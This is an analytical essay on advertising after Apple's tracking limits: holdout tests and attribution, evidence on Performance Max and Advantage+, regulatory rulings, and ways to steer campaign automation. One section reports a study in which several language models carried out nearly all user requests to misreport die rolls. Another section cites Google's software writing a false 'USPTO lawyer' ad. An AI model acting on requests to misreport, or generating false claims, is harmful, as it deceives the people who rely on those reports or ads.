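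The economist Reinhold Kesler followed more than 580,000 apps in Apple's store and reached a similar result. PPC Land reports that the tracking limits raised the share of apps with an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points relative to Google's store, so developers did not abandon advertising. They seem to have collected more data themselves. Among the apps that survived to 2025, the share disclosing that they collect data tied to an identified user rose from 10.4 to 24.1 per cent. Part of that rise may reflect better disclosure, since Apple had only just begun to require such labels when the study started.

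Publishers, the websites and apps that sell ad space, may also have recovered from an earlier restriction. In September 2020, Apple blocked third-party cookies, small files that let ad companies follow people between websites, in all iPhone browsers. *Privacy Interventions and Publishers' Revenues* (Kircher, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) compared iPhone and Android traffic in a sample of 100,000 ad views a month. Publishers' revenue per view from iPhone users fell only temporarily. For a while, views on desktop computers earned more, apparently because advertisers bid more for people they could still identify. Kircher and colleagues suspect the industry developed other ways to target ads.

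They also summarise an earlier study of ATT, based on price estimates from Facebook's ad tools, which found that ad prices fell by 10 per cent and conversion rates by 7.5 per cent. These drops are far smaller than a 37 per cent drop in clicks, though the studies measured different things. Not every loss faded, and in the 2024 draft by Aridor and colleagues, the revenue gap opened over about three months and then stayed roughly constant for the rest of the 18 months they studied.

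### Meta's $10 billion

When Meta reported its results for the fourth quarter of 2021, it told investors that Apple's changes would cost it on the order of $10 billion in 2022. Evan Spiegel, the head of Snap, had already blamed Apple for disappointing revenue in the autumn of 2021. Both companies had a reason to blame someone else. The blog Pixel Envy suggested in *‘Unclear Effects’ Postscript* that ATT might be "a useful scapegoat" for social networks that were losing relevance, and noted that Meta had issued its warnings for several quarters while its ad sales kept rising.

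Mobile Dev Memo's *The ATT recession* argues that a weak economy cannot explain the 2022 slump at the big social platforms. American holiday retail spending rose by 7.6 per cent that year, and many other digital advertising companies grew strongly through the third quarter. This makes a general downturn an unlikely cause, but it does not rule out competition from TikTok.

Meta made up the loss long ago. By the third quarter of 2026, it was taking in $10 billion from advertising about every two weeks. This recovery does not prove that the original estimate was exaggerated, because Meta has also gained users, sold more ads and rebuilt its prediction models since then.

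### Whether lost data pushed advertisers into automation

Apple's limits may have encouraged automation, and the timing fits. Google launched Performance Max in November 2021, seven months after Apple's prompt, and Meta introduced Advantage+ shopping campaigns in 2022. A plausible mechanism is that automation lets advertisers pool scarce data. A shop that makes 40 sales a week from Meta ads and divides them among eight hand-picked audiences has about five sales in each, many of them estimates, so it can hardly tell a good audience from a bad one. If it runs one campaign and lets the software choose the audience, the software can learn from all 40. Small advertisers lost most in both Aridor's and Wernerfelt's studies, and they would have had the strongest reason to combine their campaigns. Meta also changed the campaign setup it recommended to advertisers who wanted to reach iPhone users.

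But automation was well under way before 2021. Google had been loosening its keyword matching for years and already offered Smart Shopping. Before Apple's change, nearly 93 per cent of the Meta campaigns that Aridor and colleagues studied were optimised for purchases or other actions outside the platform. These advertisers chose the result they wanted and let Meta's software find the people. After the change, they moved hardly any of their Meta spending to goals that Meta could still observe directly, such as clicks. They kept asking for purchases and accepted that Meta would estimate some of them.

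The stronger objection is that Google launched the more radical product, Performance Max, even though it had lost less data and was gaining advertisers from Meta. Google had lost less data because its search business relies mainly on what people type into its own site. Apple's change may still have brought Performance Max customers, because some of the money that left Meta went to Google just before Google began promoting the format.

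A sharper test would compare how quickly advertisers with mostly iPhone customers and those with mostly Android customers adopted Advantage+. If lost data led advertisers to adopt it, those with mostly iPhone customers should have done so sooner. Aridor and colleagues did not make this comparison. They recorded which platform received the money and each campaign's goal, but not how much of the campaign the advertiser left to the software.

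The evidence suggests that Apple's change made hand-built campaigns on Meta harder to run and advertisers more dependent on Meta's estimates, but did not start the move to automation. The change also makes it harder to tell why shops automated later, because most lost data at the same time. A shop that automated in 2022 may have done so because it could no longer see its own results, whatever its rivals were doing.

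### Rulings on Apple's prompt

Competition authorities in Europe have since examined whether Apple imposed stricter terms on others than on itself. France's authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 over the design of the prompt. According to the University of Hamburg, the authority used the study by Aridor and colleagues to rebut Apple's argument that ATT had not harmed advertisers. Italy's authority fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025 and, according to Kesler, cited his work.

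Germany reached a settlement instead. Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* reports that the Federal Cartel Office found that Apple's own apps had more favourable consent prompts than other developers' apps. In August 2026 the office made Apple's commitments binding for seven years, and a trustee will monitor them. According to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026), Apple must drop the raised-hand warning symbol and the word "tracking", give publishers up to 4,000 characters to explain why ads pay for their apps, and let them avoid asking the same user for consent twice. ZAW, a German advertising association and one of the complainants, welcomed the result in *Apple must amend ATTF rules found to be in breach* (2026) but said that the commitments fell short of the office's own findings.

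In October 2026 Poland's competition authority, UOKiK, ordered Apple to change the policy because other publishers faced extra consent steps that Apple's own advertising avoided, according to the Warsaw Business Journal's *UOKiK intervenes in Apple’s App Tracking Transparency policy* (2026). In Britain, a former antitrust official has filed a $2.7 billion class action against Apple over the same policy, according to AppleInsider's *Apple sued over App Tracking Transparency in $2.7 billion class action* (2026).

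As of early December 2026, Apple still requires apps to ask before they track. Apple has four months from receiving the German decision of 13 August to change its prompt there, so the new wording should appear around mid-December or soon after. If it leads more people to agree, platforms will be able to trace more purchases by German iPhone users than by those in countries with the old wording. Researchers could then study the reverse of the 2021 change by checking whether advertisers who regain some of the data also take back some decisions from automated systems.

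## Controlled experiments on automated campaigns and on goal-only delegation

Apple's change gave researchers an accidental experiment. Advertisers and platforms can also run experiments by withholding an ad from a random group of people and comparing their purchases with everyone else's. Wernerfelt and colleagues did this inside Meta to estimate the value of the lost tracking data. The same method can show whether Performance Max and Advantage+ bring in more sales than campaigns that people run by hand. Other experiments have studied what people ask for when they delegate and can state only a goal, and what makes them willing to accept a machine's decisions.

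### Measuring what ads cause

Incrementality is the part of the result that the ads caused. Measuring it requires knowing what would have happened without the ads, and Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining incrementality* that nobody can observe that. A holdout test estimates it from a random group of people who do not get the ads.

Suppose a shop splits 200,000 people at random into two equal groups. It spends $10,000 showing ads to the first group and shows none to the second. In the first group 1,200 people buy, and in the second 1,000 do. Each order is worth $50, and the platform credits the ads with 900 orders.

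| | Platform's count | Holdout test |
|---|---|---|
| Orders due to the ads | 900 | 200 |
| Sales due to the ads | $45,000 | $10,000 |
| ROAS | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Cost per order | $11.11 | $50 |

The attributed ROAS is 4.5 and the incremental ROAS is 1.0. At least 700 of the credited orders would have come in anyway. If the shop keeps half of each sale after paying for the goods, it has lost $5,000, although its dashboard implies a profit of $12,500.

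The 200 is an estimate, because two random groups rarely buy exactly the same amount. With groups this size, the true figure is probably between about 110 and 290 orders, which puts the incremental ROAS between 0.5 and 1.5. That is precise enough for the shop to conclude that it is losing money. With 10,000 people in each group and the same buying rates, the test would count 120 buyers against 100, and the shop could not be sure that the ads had increased sales.

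Facebook runs holdout tests for advertisers on Facebook and Instagram at no extra charge. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) describes the procedure. Facebook randomly assigns everyone in the target audience to a test group or a control group. As in Wernerfelt's experiment, when the advertiser's ad wins an auction for someone in the control group, that person sees the runner-up ad instead.

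Many people in the test group never see the ad either, because they don't use Facebook that month or another advertiser outbids the shop. In the median experiment, 23 per cent of the test group never saw it. Facebook still compares the whole test group with the whole control group, because the people who saw the ad were not chosen at random.

A user holdout has two weaknesses. The advertiser has to trust the platform's figures, and in November 2020 Facebook disclosed that a bug in its testing tool had produced incorrect figures for about a year. The platform also has to match purchases to people. If it can match only half of the orders, it will count 600 buyers against 500 instead of 1,200 against 1,000. The lift is still 20 per cent, but the incremental sales will look half as large as they are unless the platform corrects for the missing orders.

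A geographic holdout needs no data about individuals. The advertiser divides the country into groups of regions with similar sales, turns the ads off in one group and compares total sales, including those in physical shops and on Amazon. Suppose two groups normally sell the same amount. During the test, the regions with ads sell $1.10 million and the others $1.05 million. If the ads cost $40,000, they brought in $50,000 of extra sales, an incremental ROAS of 1.25. But a country has few regions, and their sales also change for reasons unrelated to the ads. A 1 per cent difference caused by the weather or a rival's promotion would be about $10,500, a fifth of the measured effect.

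Both kinds of test cost the advertiser sales while part of the market sees no ads. Experiments also take engineering work, and advertisers will not run one for every campaign or audience, according to *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026). Google has been slow to make experiments easy for users of Performance Max, its most automated product. It opened the self-serve version of Conversion Lift, its incrementality test, to eligible Search and Performance Max campaigns in October 2026 (Adegbola, 2026, *Google opens Conversion Lift to Search and Performance Max*), almost five years after Performance Max launched.

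### Estimates made without a holdout

An advertiser without a control group might compare people who saw the ad with people who did not, but this overstates the ad's effect because the software shows ads to people who are already likely to buy. Suppose that 77,000 of the 100,000 people in the shop's test group saw the ad and 1,080 of them bought, a rate of 1.4 per cent. Of the 23,000 who did not see it, 120 bought, or 0.5 per cent. By this comparison, the ad almost tripled the buying rate. The control group, which saw no ads, made 1,000 purchases. If about 120 of those came from the kind of people the ad does not reach, the 77,000 who saw it would have made about 880 purchases anyway, so the ad increased their purchases by about 23 per cent.

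Gordon and colleagues tested whether better statistics could correct for this. They took 663 randomised experiments that advertisers had run on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020 and tried to reproduce the results using only the test groups. They had more than 5,000 data points on each user, including Facebook's own prediction of whether the person would respond to the ad. One method, matching, compared people who saw the ad with people who did not but had a similar estimated chance of seeing it. The other, double machine learning, used separate models to predict who sees the ad and who buys, then looked for a link between the two models' prediction errors.

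| Median lift | Randomised test | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases and other final steps, the median estimate from even the better method was almost five times too high. Both methods made smaller errors for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. Gordon and colleagues think that advertisers and their measurement firms, who have less data than Facebook, would do no better. Moakler works at Meta and the other two at Northwestern University. Each experiment had at least a million people in its test group, and all of them predate Apple's change, Performance Max and Advantage+.

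The same three researchers have since found a cheaper substitute for some experiments. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2026), they trained a model on 2,226 Meta experiments to predict how a campaign would have performed in a randomised test. In campaigns the model had not seen, it explained 88 per cent of the variation in incremental conversions per dollar. The industry's standard count, which credits the last ad clicked within seven days, explained 19 per cent. Yet in 80 to 88 per cent of campaigns, a manager using the standard count would have made the same decision as one with the experimental result about whether the campaign was worth running.

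Attribution can also overstate or understate the effect of ads. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) reports 18 rounds of experiments in up to eight markets, which showed that raw attribution substantially overstates what ads add. The researchers withheld the size of the gap as commercially sensitive. *The Meta Report* (2025) by Haus, which sells incrementality tests to advertisers, found that when clients counted only sales that followed a click within seven days, Meta's dashboard understated the incremental sales on their own websites by 15 per cent on average. That count misses people who see an ad, do not click, and buy later.

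### A/B tests and their audiences

Google and Meta also offer A/B tests, which compare two versions of a campaign but have no group without ads. In *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (2024), Michael Braun and Eric Schwartz explain why these do not work like ordinary experiments. Their example is a landscaper who tests an ad about beautiful gardens against one about saving water. The platform randomly decides which of the two ads each person may see, but its software then selects different kinds of people to show each ad to. Braun and Schwartz call this divergent delivery.

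Showing each ad to a different mix of people can reverse the result of a test. Suppose a landscaper tests an ad about beauty against one about water. The beauty ad gets a response from 5 per cent of nature lovers and 2 per cent of home decorators, and the water ad from 4 and 1 per cent, so the beauty ad is better for both groups. If the software shows the beauty ad to four decorators for every nature lover, its overall rate is 2.6 per cent. If it shows the water ad to four nature lovers for every decorator, that ad's rate is 3.4 per cent. The landscaper concludes that customers care more about water, and may rebuild her brand around it. She cannot check, because the platform does not report these types to her.

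Braun and Schwartz, funded by Southern Methodist University, documented the pattern in a single field test. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), a team made up largely of Meta employees, then measured it on a large scale in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*. They compared the groups in 3,204 of Meta's holdout tests and 181,890 of its A/B tests on 86 characteristics, and treated a gap of more than 0.2 standard deviations as meaningful. In the holdout tests, 0.16 per cent of the gaps were that large, about what sound randomisation would produce, compared with 22 per cent in the A/B tests.

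Burtch and colleagues regard divergent delivery as a deliberate feature, since advertisers usually want to know how each version will perform when the software chooses its audience. The imbalance disappeared in tests where both versions had the same objective, targeting, budget, bidding and placements, but only three of the 181,890 tests met all these conditions. In their own case study, they had to restrict placement to the Facebook feed. An advertiser who wants to learn which of her ads is more persuasive therefore has to make some of the decisions that Advantage+ would otherwise make for her.

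Meta's A/B tests are also a poor way to compare an automated campaign with a manual one, because they count the conversions attributed to the ads rather than those the ads caused. Suppose an automated campaign gets credit for 900 orders and causes 200, while a manual campaign with the same budget gets credit for 600 and causes 300. The A/B test will favour the automated one.

Google offers an experiment that measures what Performance Max adds to an advertiser's existing Search, Video and Display campaigns, by default splitting traffic in half. According to Google's *Set up Uplift experiments for Performance Max*, Google chooses the "comparable campaigns" unless the advertiser edits the list, which can't be changed once the experiment has ended. An advertiser who never reviews the list therefore lets Google choose the comparison for its own product. The result also depends on which conversions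 count. Suppose shoppers search for a shop's name, and those in one half click a Performance Max ad while those in the other half click the free link to the same shop. Sales are equal, but a count of attributed conversions would show an uplift.

### The platforms' own results

Microsoft Advertising's *Providing more transparency for your Performance Max campaigns* (2026) reports that users of Microsoft's own Performance Max product got 8 per cent more incremental conversions on average. The only support is a footnote citing "Microsoft internal data, Global, September 2024 – September 2025". The word "incremental" implies a holdout, but Microsoft describes none, and it does not say how many advertisers it studied or whether they also spent more. An advertiser who spends 10 per cent more to get 8 per cent more conversions pays a higher price for each. Microsoft adds that the uplift was larger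 for advertisers who put more of their budget into the product, but this could be because the product works better with more money or because advertisers for whom it worked moved more money into it.

Meta claims that the median cost per conversion was 22.6 per cent lower without targeting exclusions. MediaPost reported the figure without a sample size or a method, so it is unclear whether Meta assigned campaigns at random or whether the ads caused the conversions. The lower cost could come from better choices by the software, or from ads that reach more people who were already about to buy.

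### Outside tests of Advantage+

Few tests of either system are independent. Microsoft and Meta sell the ads, Haus and its competitors sell measurement, and agencies earn fees for managing the campaigns. The university researchers above studied the testing methods, not whether automated campaigns beat manual ones.

The most detailed outside evidence on Advantage+ comes from Haus, whose clients ran 640 tests of Meta advertising between the start of 2024 and July 2025. Some of these tests compared Advantage+ directly with manual campaigns, mostly by turning ads off in some regions. Haus does not report how many direct comparisons there were or give a margin of error for them. It does not favor either product, but it benefits when advertisers distrust their dashboards.

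On Meta's dashboard, Advantage+ had a 2.4 per cent higher ROAS than manual campaigns. In the experiments, however, its incremental ROAS was 12 per cent lower on average, and manual campaigns did better for 58 per cent of brands. The gap may be larger at equal budgets, because the Advantage+ campaigns spent 18 per cent less a day, and a smaller budget normally earns a higher average return.

Halfway through the tests, Advantage+ was 9 per cent ahead of manual campaigns, and by the end the two were level. Haus then counted sales for about nine more days, which raised the measured return by 32 per cent for manual campaigns but by only 17 per cent for Advantage+. That difference is enough to account for the manual campaigns' entire 12 per cent lead.

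Olivia Kory, chief strategy officer at Haus, suggested in AdExchanger's *For Meta Marketers, Automation Isn't Always The Advantage (But It's Complicated)* that the software may be so good at finding buyers that it picks "people who are already going to buy". This would explain the quick results, the few delayed sales and a dashboard that overstates the ads' effect, but it has not been proved. Advantage+ does not seem to have simply targeted existing customers, since new customers made up 70 per cent of its effect, against 65 per cent for manual campaigns.

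The tests have other limits. The 12 per cent gap covers only sales on a brand's own website. Brands that also sell elsewhere got slightly more additional sales there from Advantage+ (51 per cent on top of website sales, against 43). If the same 12 per cent gap applied to those brands, counting all their sales would shrink it to about 7 per cent. The tests also predate some improvements to Andromeda, the model that selects ads for each person. And the average brand spent $14 million a year on Meta, so it presumably had skilled staff. The tests are therefore weak evidence about Mark Zuckerberg's claim that software beats the average person at these jobs.

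More than a dozen brands that had spent over three-quarters of their Meta budget on one type of campaign also tried splitting it about equally between the two. Their incremental ROAS fell by 18 per cent on average. This fits the idea that campaigns work better when they pool their data, whether or not a person chooses the audience.

A later set of tests changed the goal instead of the degree of automation. Meta's Incremental Attribution setting tells the software to aim for sales that an ad is likely to have caused. In tests from July 2024 to June 2025, brands that used it earned only 0.80 times the incremental return they got from the standard setting. Haus' *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026) reports that the ratio rose to 1.26 in the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 1.11 to 1.43. The usual 95 per cent interval would run from roughly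 1.04 to 1.53, so the advantage is probably real but could be small. In that year the ratio was 1.38 for brands that sell only directly to customers and 1.02 for those with other sales channels. Haus warns that direct sellers ran a larger share of the later tests, which explains part of the improvement. Still, if Advantage+ wastes money because it pursues attributed sales, changing its goal may be cheaper than returning to manual campaigns.

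### Outside tests of Performance Max

Most published tests of Performance Max examine narrower choices, such as whether its ads should appear on searches for the brand's name. In Haus' *PMAX Experiments Revealed* (2024), advertisers divided the country into three groups of regions. One group saw no Performance Max ads, one saw ads that could appear on brand searches, and one saw ads that could not. Each version of the ads brought in more total revenue in half of the tests, but excluding brand searches produced 24 per cent more incremental revenue on average because its wins were larger. In every test that measured new customers, excluding brand searches lowered the cost of acquiring them, by 40 per cent on average.

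One client, the kitchenware company Caraway, got a very different result. It earned 1.95 times as much incremental revenue with brand searches as without them, and 1.75 times as much from new customers. Haus does not give the spending, but if Caraway's test was among those that measured the cost of new customers, and new customers placed similar orders in both versions, the version with brand searches must have spent at least 1.75 times as much. Google's dashboard overstated Caraway's results with brand searches by 33 per cent, far less than in the shop example above.

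In July 2026, Kaitlin McGrew of the agency PMG said that several clients had moved money into Performance Max after tests against ordinary Shopping campaigns, raising their spending on it by an average of 10 per cent. PPC Land, which reported her account, does not describe the tests. The increase shows that the clients found the results persuasive, but not whether those results were incremental.

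In one of the more widely reported comparisons, Google and the measurement firm Fospha supported 25 retailers for three months in late 2025, according to PPC Land's *The Google channel mix secret that doubled ROAS for 25 ecommerce brands*. Fospha compared them with similar clients that had not taken part. Brands that put 10 to 20 per cent of their Google budget into Demand Gen, the visual ad format, had twice the ROAS of those that put in less than 5 per cent. But nobody assigned the brands or their budgets at random. Retailers that volunteer for such a programme may be better run or growing faster, and these also got expert help during the Christmas shopping season. The comparison cannot separate the effect of Demand Gen from these factors.

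### Asking for dishonesty through a goal

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues studied how people behave when they can give software only a goal. They asked American participants to roll a die ten times in private and report the results. Participants earned the number they reported, in cents, for each roll, so an honest participant could expect about 35 cents and one who always reported a six got 60.

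The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four ways of reporting. The first group reported its own rolls. The second wrote rules telling a machine what to report for each of the six possible rolls. The third chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from. The fourth only set a dial that ran from "maximise accuracy" to "maximise profit", with five settings in between.

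About 95 per cent of those who reported die rolls themselves were honest, compared with about 75 per cent of those who wrote rules for a machine, 50 per cent of those who chose examples and 15 per cent of those who set a goal. Köbis and colleagues explain the difference by the moral discomfort of cheating, which is greater for someone who has to spell out a lie, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6", than for someone who can turn a dial towards profit and let the machine produce the false report.

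The 15 per cent figure is a less reliable measure of intent than it seems. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who turned it at random would count as honest about 14 per cent of the time. Some participants may also have seen a setting one notch away from accuracy as a harmless compromise. The researchers got the same result with different labels on the dial, but this does not rule out either possibility. The result is also hard to apply to business, because lying was the only way to earn more in the game, so "maximise profit" came close to an instruction to lie. Software told to get a shop the most sales has many honest ways to do so.

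A second study had 801 participants, and those in the three machine groups could choose to report for themselves. The researchers expected more people to delegate when the machine gave them cover for cheating, but about half delegated whichever method they had. Those who delegated were about as dishonest as in the first study, but there was no sign that people sought out the dial to cheat. The study therefore gives no reason to think that advertisers choose goal-only campaigns to avoid responsibility for what the ads say.

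A third study replaced the dial with written instructions. Of 390 participants, about a quarter asked for some cheating, close to the share among those who had written rules, and they asked for about as much from human agents as from machines. About half of the human agents who received a request to cheat fully refused, though the researchers paid them to comply. According to the working-paper version, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 per cent of such requests and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's own instructions, reduced the models' compliance most. A general reminder about fairness worked less well. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about those on sale in late 2026.

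In the die-roll experiments, the stakes were a few cents, lying lost nobody money, and participants had no reputations or rivals to consider. But a final study used a tax-reporting game in which cheating harmed others. Köbis and colleagues also mention a real case closer to advertising, in which authorities penalised a writing tool that turned vague prompts into specific but false product reviews. The user of such a tool asks only for a good review, much as an advertiser asks only for sales.

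### Accepting an algorithm that one can adjust

People often reject an algorithm after they see it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies on how to reduce it. Participants, who could earn money for accuracy, chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could change its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result.

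This held even when Dietvorst and colleagues allowed only very small changes, and the size of the permitted change made little difference. People seem to care more about having some control than about how much they have. A tight limit also restricts how much their changes can worsen the forecast. If an algorithm is wrong by 10 points on average and a person by 15, someone who can change the algorithm's forecast by no more than 2 points will be wrong by at most 12 on average.

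The controls Google has given back to advertisers resemble these small adjustments. A channel ranking often has no effect on what the software buys, but it may still make an advertiser more comfortable with Performance Max. McGrew of PMG told the trade press that added controls and reports had increased her clients' spending on it. Her clients had also run tests in the meantime, and better reports are useful in their own right, so the increase is weak evidence that control itself made them more comfortable.

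Dietvorst's participants gained by accepting the algorithm because it forecast better than they did, and its makers earned nothing from its use. The ad market also differs from the laboratory because Meta earns money whenever an advertiser uses Advantage+, which did worse than manual campaigns for 58 per cent of the brands in Haus's direct comparisons. If a small control had persuaded one of those brands to use Advantage+ instead of manual campaigns, the choice would have been expensive.

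Aversion to algorithms is not universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's, and point to the popularity of services such as the robo-adviser Betterment. The disagreement may arise partly because Dietvorst and colleagues studied people who knew that the algorithm was imperfect. An advertiser on Performance Max usually knows that its algorithm is imperfect too, but unlike the participants in these experiments, she has competitors. The experiments therefore cannot show whether her rivals' use of a system would lead her to accept it even if she could not adjust it.

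## How advertisers steer automated campaigns

Advertisers cannot set bids in Performance Max, but they supply many of the numbers used to calculate them. The software bids in proportion to the conversion value it predicts, so doubling the value assigned to a phone call doubles bids for likely callers relative to bids for everyone else. Advertisers' ads, product catalogues and exclusions also affect what the software can show and where it can buy ad space.

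### Which conversions count, and for how much

Suppose a firm has $6,000 to spend this month and finds customers through web forms and phone calls. Each customer is worth $1,000.

| | Web forms | Phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per conversion | $20 | $60 |
| Share who become customers | 2% | 15% |
| Conversions for $6,000 | 300 | 100 |
| Customers for $6,000 | 6 | 15 |
| Cost per customer | $1,000 | $400 |
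| Average value of one conversion | $20 | $150 |

If the firm counts a form and a call as one conversion each and asks for as many conversions as possible, the software buys 300 forms, which produce 6 customers. If the firm values a form at $20 and a call at $150 and asks for the highest total value, the software buys 100 calls, which produce 15 customers. The CPA rises from $20 to $60, so a manager who judges the campaign by CPA will think it has got worse.

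The values can be rough when only the budget limits spending, because the software then compares value per dollar and chooses calls as long as the firm values a call at more than three times a form. A guess of $100 for a call would also have brought 15 customers. With a ROAS target, the size of the values matters as well as their ratio, because doubling every value has the same effect on bids as halving the target. The example also assumes fixed prices, but in a real auction each extra call tends to cost more than the last. The software should keep buying calls until the next one costs $150, when a call returns no more per dollar than a form.

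In a guide to conversion values, Google advises advertisers to use at least two different values and to avoid zero. It also recommends bidding towards a single stage on the way to a sale, one that comes fairly soon after the click and happens at least 15 times a month. The firm in the example therefore has to compromise. Signed customers are its most accurate goal, but it gets 15 at best and may wait weeks for each. Calls are more frequent but less accurate as a goal.

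The firm can work out the 2 and 15 per cent figures only if it records the outcome of each enquiry. These records are first-party data, which a business collects directly from its customers. Such data has become more important since Apple limited tracking. Google lets advertisers upload sales that are later made offline, and recommends doing so daily. The software can then learn which forms lead to sales, instead of treating every form as worth the $20 average.

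Google's evidence for this approach is a customer story in which Mitsubishi Motors raised its ROAS by 107 per cent by using online signs of offline sales as conversion values. But ROAS is conversion value divided by ad spend, so a company can raise it without selling more by changing what it counts as value. Google does not say how Mitsubishi calculated its earlier ROAS.

### Paying more for some customers

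A conversion value rule changes a conversion's value according to the customer's location, device or audience. Google's *Impact of conversion value rules on Smart Bidding and performance* describes a business that values every lead at $5 but knows that leads from California are worth twice as much. A rule doubles the value of those leads, and the software applies the rule in each auction. Google may prevent advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from using some of these conditions.

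Advertisers should use conversion value rules only for differences in how much a conversion is worth. According to Google's *About conversion value rules*, the software already allows for places, devices and audiences that convert more often. Suppose Californians are twice as likely to become leads, and their leads are worth twice as much. Bids for Californians should then be four times as high as for other people. A rule that multiplies the value by two is enough, because the software supplies the other factor of two. If the advertiser sets the multiplier to four, the bids will be eight times as high.

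Google offers a similar adjustment for new customers. The advertiser states how much extra a new customer is worth, and Google's software adds that sum to the purchase value when it bids. If a shop adds $30 to a $50 order, the software bids as though the order were worth $80. At a ROAS target of 4, it can spend $20 to win that order, so the $50 the customer pays is only 2.5 times the ad spend. This makes sense if new customers come back, but the shop has to check that they do.

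Google's *About customer lifecycle goals* describes further options. A campaign can bid only for new customers, which Google recommends mainly to advertisers with a separate budget for finding them. It can also bid more for new people who resemble the advertiser's best customers, or for lapsed customers. The advertiser uploads a list for these and decides who belongs on it, such as anyone who has not bought for a year.

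These options depend on the advertiser's customer lists. Search Engine Land's *How to use Performance Max for high-value customer acquisition and retention* warns that bidding only for new customers is "only as good as the data" the advertiser passes to Google. If a shop uploads only last year's buyers, the software may treat earlier customers as new and pay the $30 premium for people who were coming back anyway, though Google's automatic detection may catch some of them.

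### Ads, products and exclusions

The ads an advertiser supplies affect both who responds and where the software can place them. Practical Ecommerce, a trade site, describes a Google feature called AI Brief that takes instructions in plain language. One sample instruction is to put prices in the ads, so that people who would not pay them don't click. If clicks cost $1 each, and 100 people click on an ad without a price and two buy, each sale costs $50 in advertising. If showing the price deters 60 of the people who would not have bought, each sale costs $20.

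Performance Max's text rules cover only the wording that Google generates. Google's *Use text guidelines with Performance Max and Search campaigns (beta)* explains that a banned term blocks those exact words in one language. Banning the dollar sign does not stop the software from writing "Shoes for less than $50". A written restriction works by meaning and applies in every language, so "Don't generate assets with prices" would block that line. The software accepts only firm requirements, so it cannot act on a request to mention free shipping whenever possible. It also cannot act on a demand for a 1,000 per cent return.

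The software company Adalysis reports that Google's software wrote an ad calling a trademark specialist a "USPTO lawyer", as if the firm worked for the United States Patent and Trademark Office. Somebody had to read the ad to find the mistake, and the firm then banned the term "USPTO". The ban removed the false claim, but it also prevents the software from writing that the firm files applications with the USPTO, which is true.

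A retailer's product catalogue, or feed, determines what the software can advertise. *4 reasons why Google is no longer a Black Box*, by smec, a company that manages Google Ads for retailers, gives the example of a shop that lists 1,000 products. The software puts the budget into the 50 that sell early. The other 950 never appear, so they never build the sales record that would lead the software to show them. The retailer can group products by margin, stock or past sales and give each group its own target. It can also supply the feed without adding images, text or video, which pushes most of the spending towards Shopping ads.

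Exclusions stop the software from buying certain ad slots, however valuable it estimates them to be. Advertisers can exclude brands, search terms and websites, and in AI Max they can also block individual pages of their own site as landing pages, according to Google. smec says that it has seen retailers who ship only within the United States pay for ads on Polish websites. The software might eventually have learned to avoid these sites, but the retailers knew from the start that nobody in Poland could buy from them.

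### When the stated goal is the wrong one

Most of the 300 web forms come from people who will never become customers. Frederick Vallaeys, in *Google Is Making Smart Bidding More Obedient*, lists low-quality forms, duplicate leads and missing offline results among the data problems that do the most damage when software follows a target closely. He does not describe an account where this happened. He runs Optmyzr, which sells tools for supervising Google's automation.

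Another common mistake is to optimise revenue when the business needs profit. smec gives the example of a shop that sells a $10 cable costing it $9 and a $500 television costing it $300. Google's software may sell cables easily and report a ROAS of 10. Each $10 sale would then cost $1 in advertising and earn $1 of margin, so the shop would break even before its other costs, although smec says it would go bankrupt. Televisions at a ROAS of only 5 would cost $100 each to advertise and leave $100. If the shop reports margins as conversion values, $1 for a cable and $200 for a television, the returns become 1 for cables and 2 for televisions, and the software shifts towards televisions. Google's own guide mentions profit margins as a possible value, so the software can account for profit if the advertiser supplies it.

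Ads on searches for the shop's own name can let a campaign meet its target while its other ads fall short. Suppose a campaign with a ROAS target of 4 spends $500 on such searches and gets credit for $5,000 of sales, while its other ads return only 2. Because the target applies to the average, the software can spend $1,500 on those other ads, for a total of $8,000 of sales on $2,000 of spending. If everyone who searched for the name would have bought anyway, the ads caused only $3,000 of sales, a return of 1.5. A shop that excludes its name from the campaign also has to decide whether 2 is an acceptable return and, if so, lower the target. Otherwise the campaign would nearly stop, since ads that return 2 cannot meet a target of 4.

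Most published examples of steering come from agencies and software vendors, which sell help with it. A single account, such as the one with the false USPTO ad, can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. Success stories are even weaker evidence, because an agency that takes over a poor account usually changes several things at once, and a poor account often improves a little by itself. Google's *Better control over Smart Bidding with conversion value rules* reports that Rakuten, the Japanese retailer, credits tools such as value rules with a rise of over 24 per cent in merchandise sales. Unlike Mitsubishi's ROAS, a sales total does not rise just because the company redefines value, but nobody knows what Rakuten would have sold without the rules.

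### The August 2026 change to targets

Until August 2026, many advertisers steered campaigns by combining a loose target with a tight budget. Podmore (2026), in *What Advertisers Need to Know About Google's Bid Target Changes*, describes a campaign with a CPA target of £10 that delivered conversions at £5 because the budget ran out first. Search Engine Journal reports that some advertisers set campaigns up this way on purpose.

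Between 17 and 27 August, Google rolled out the rule that pulls such campaigns towards their stated targets.

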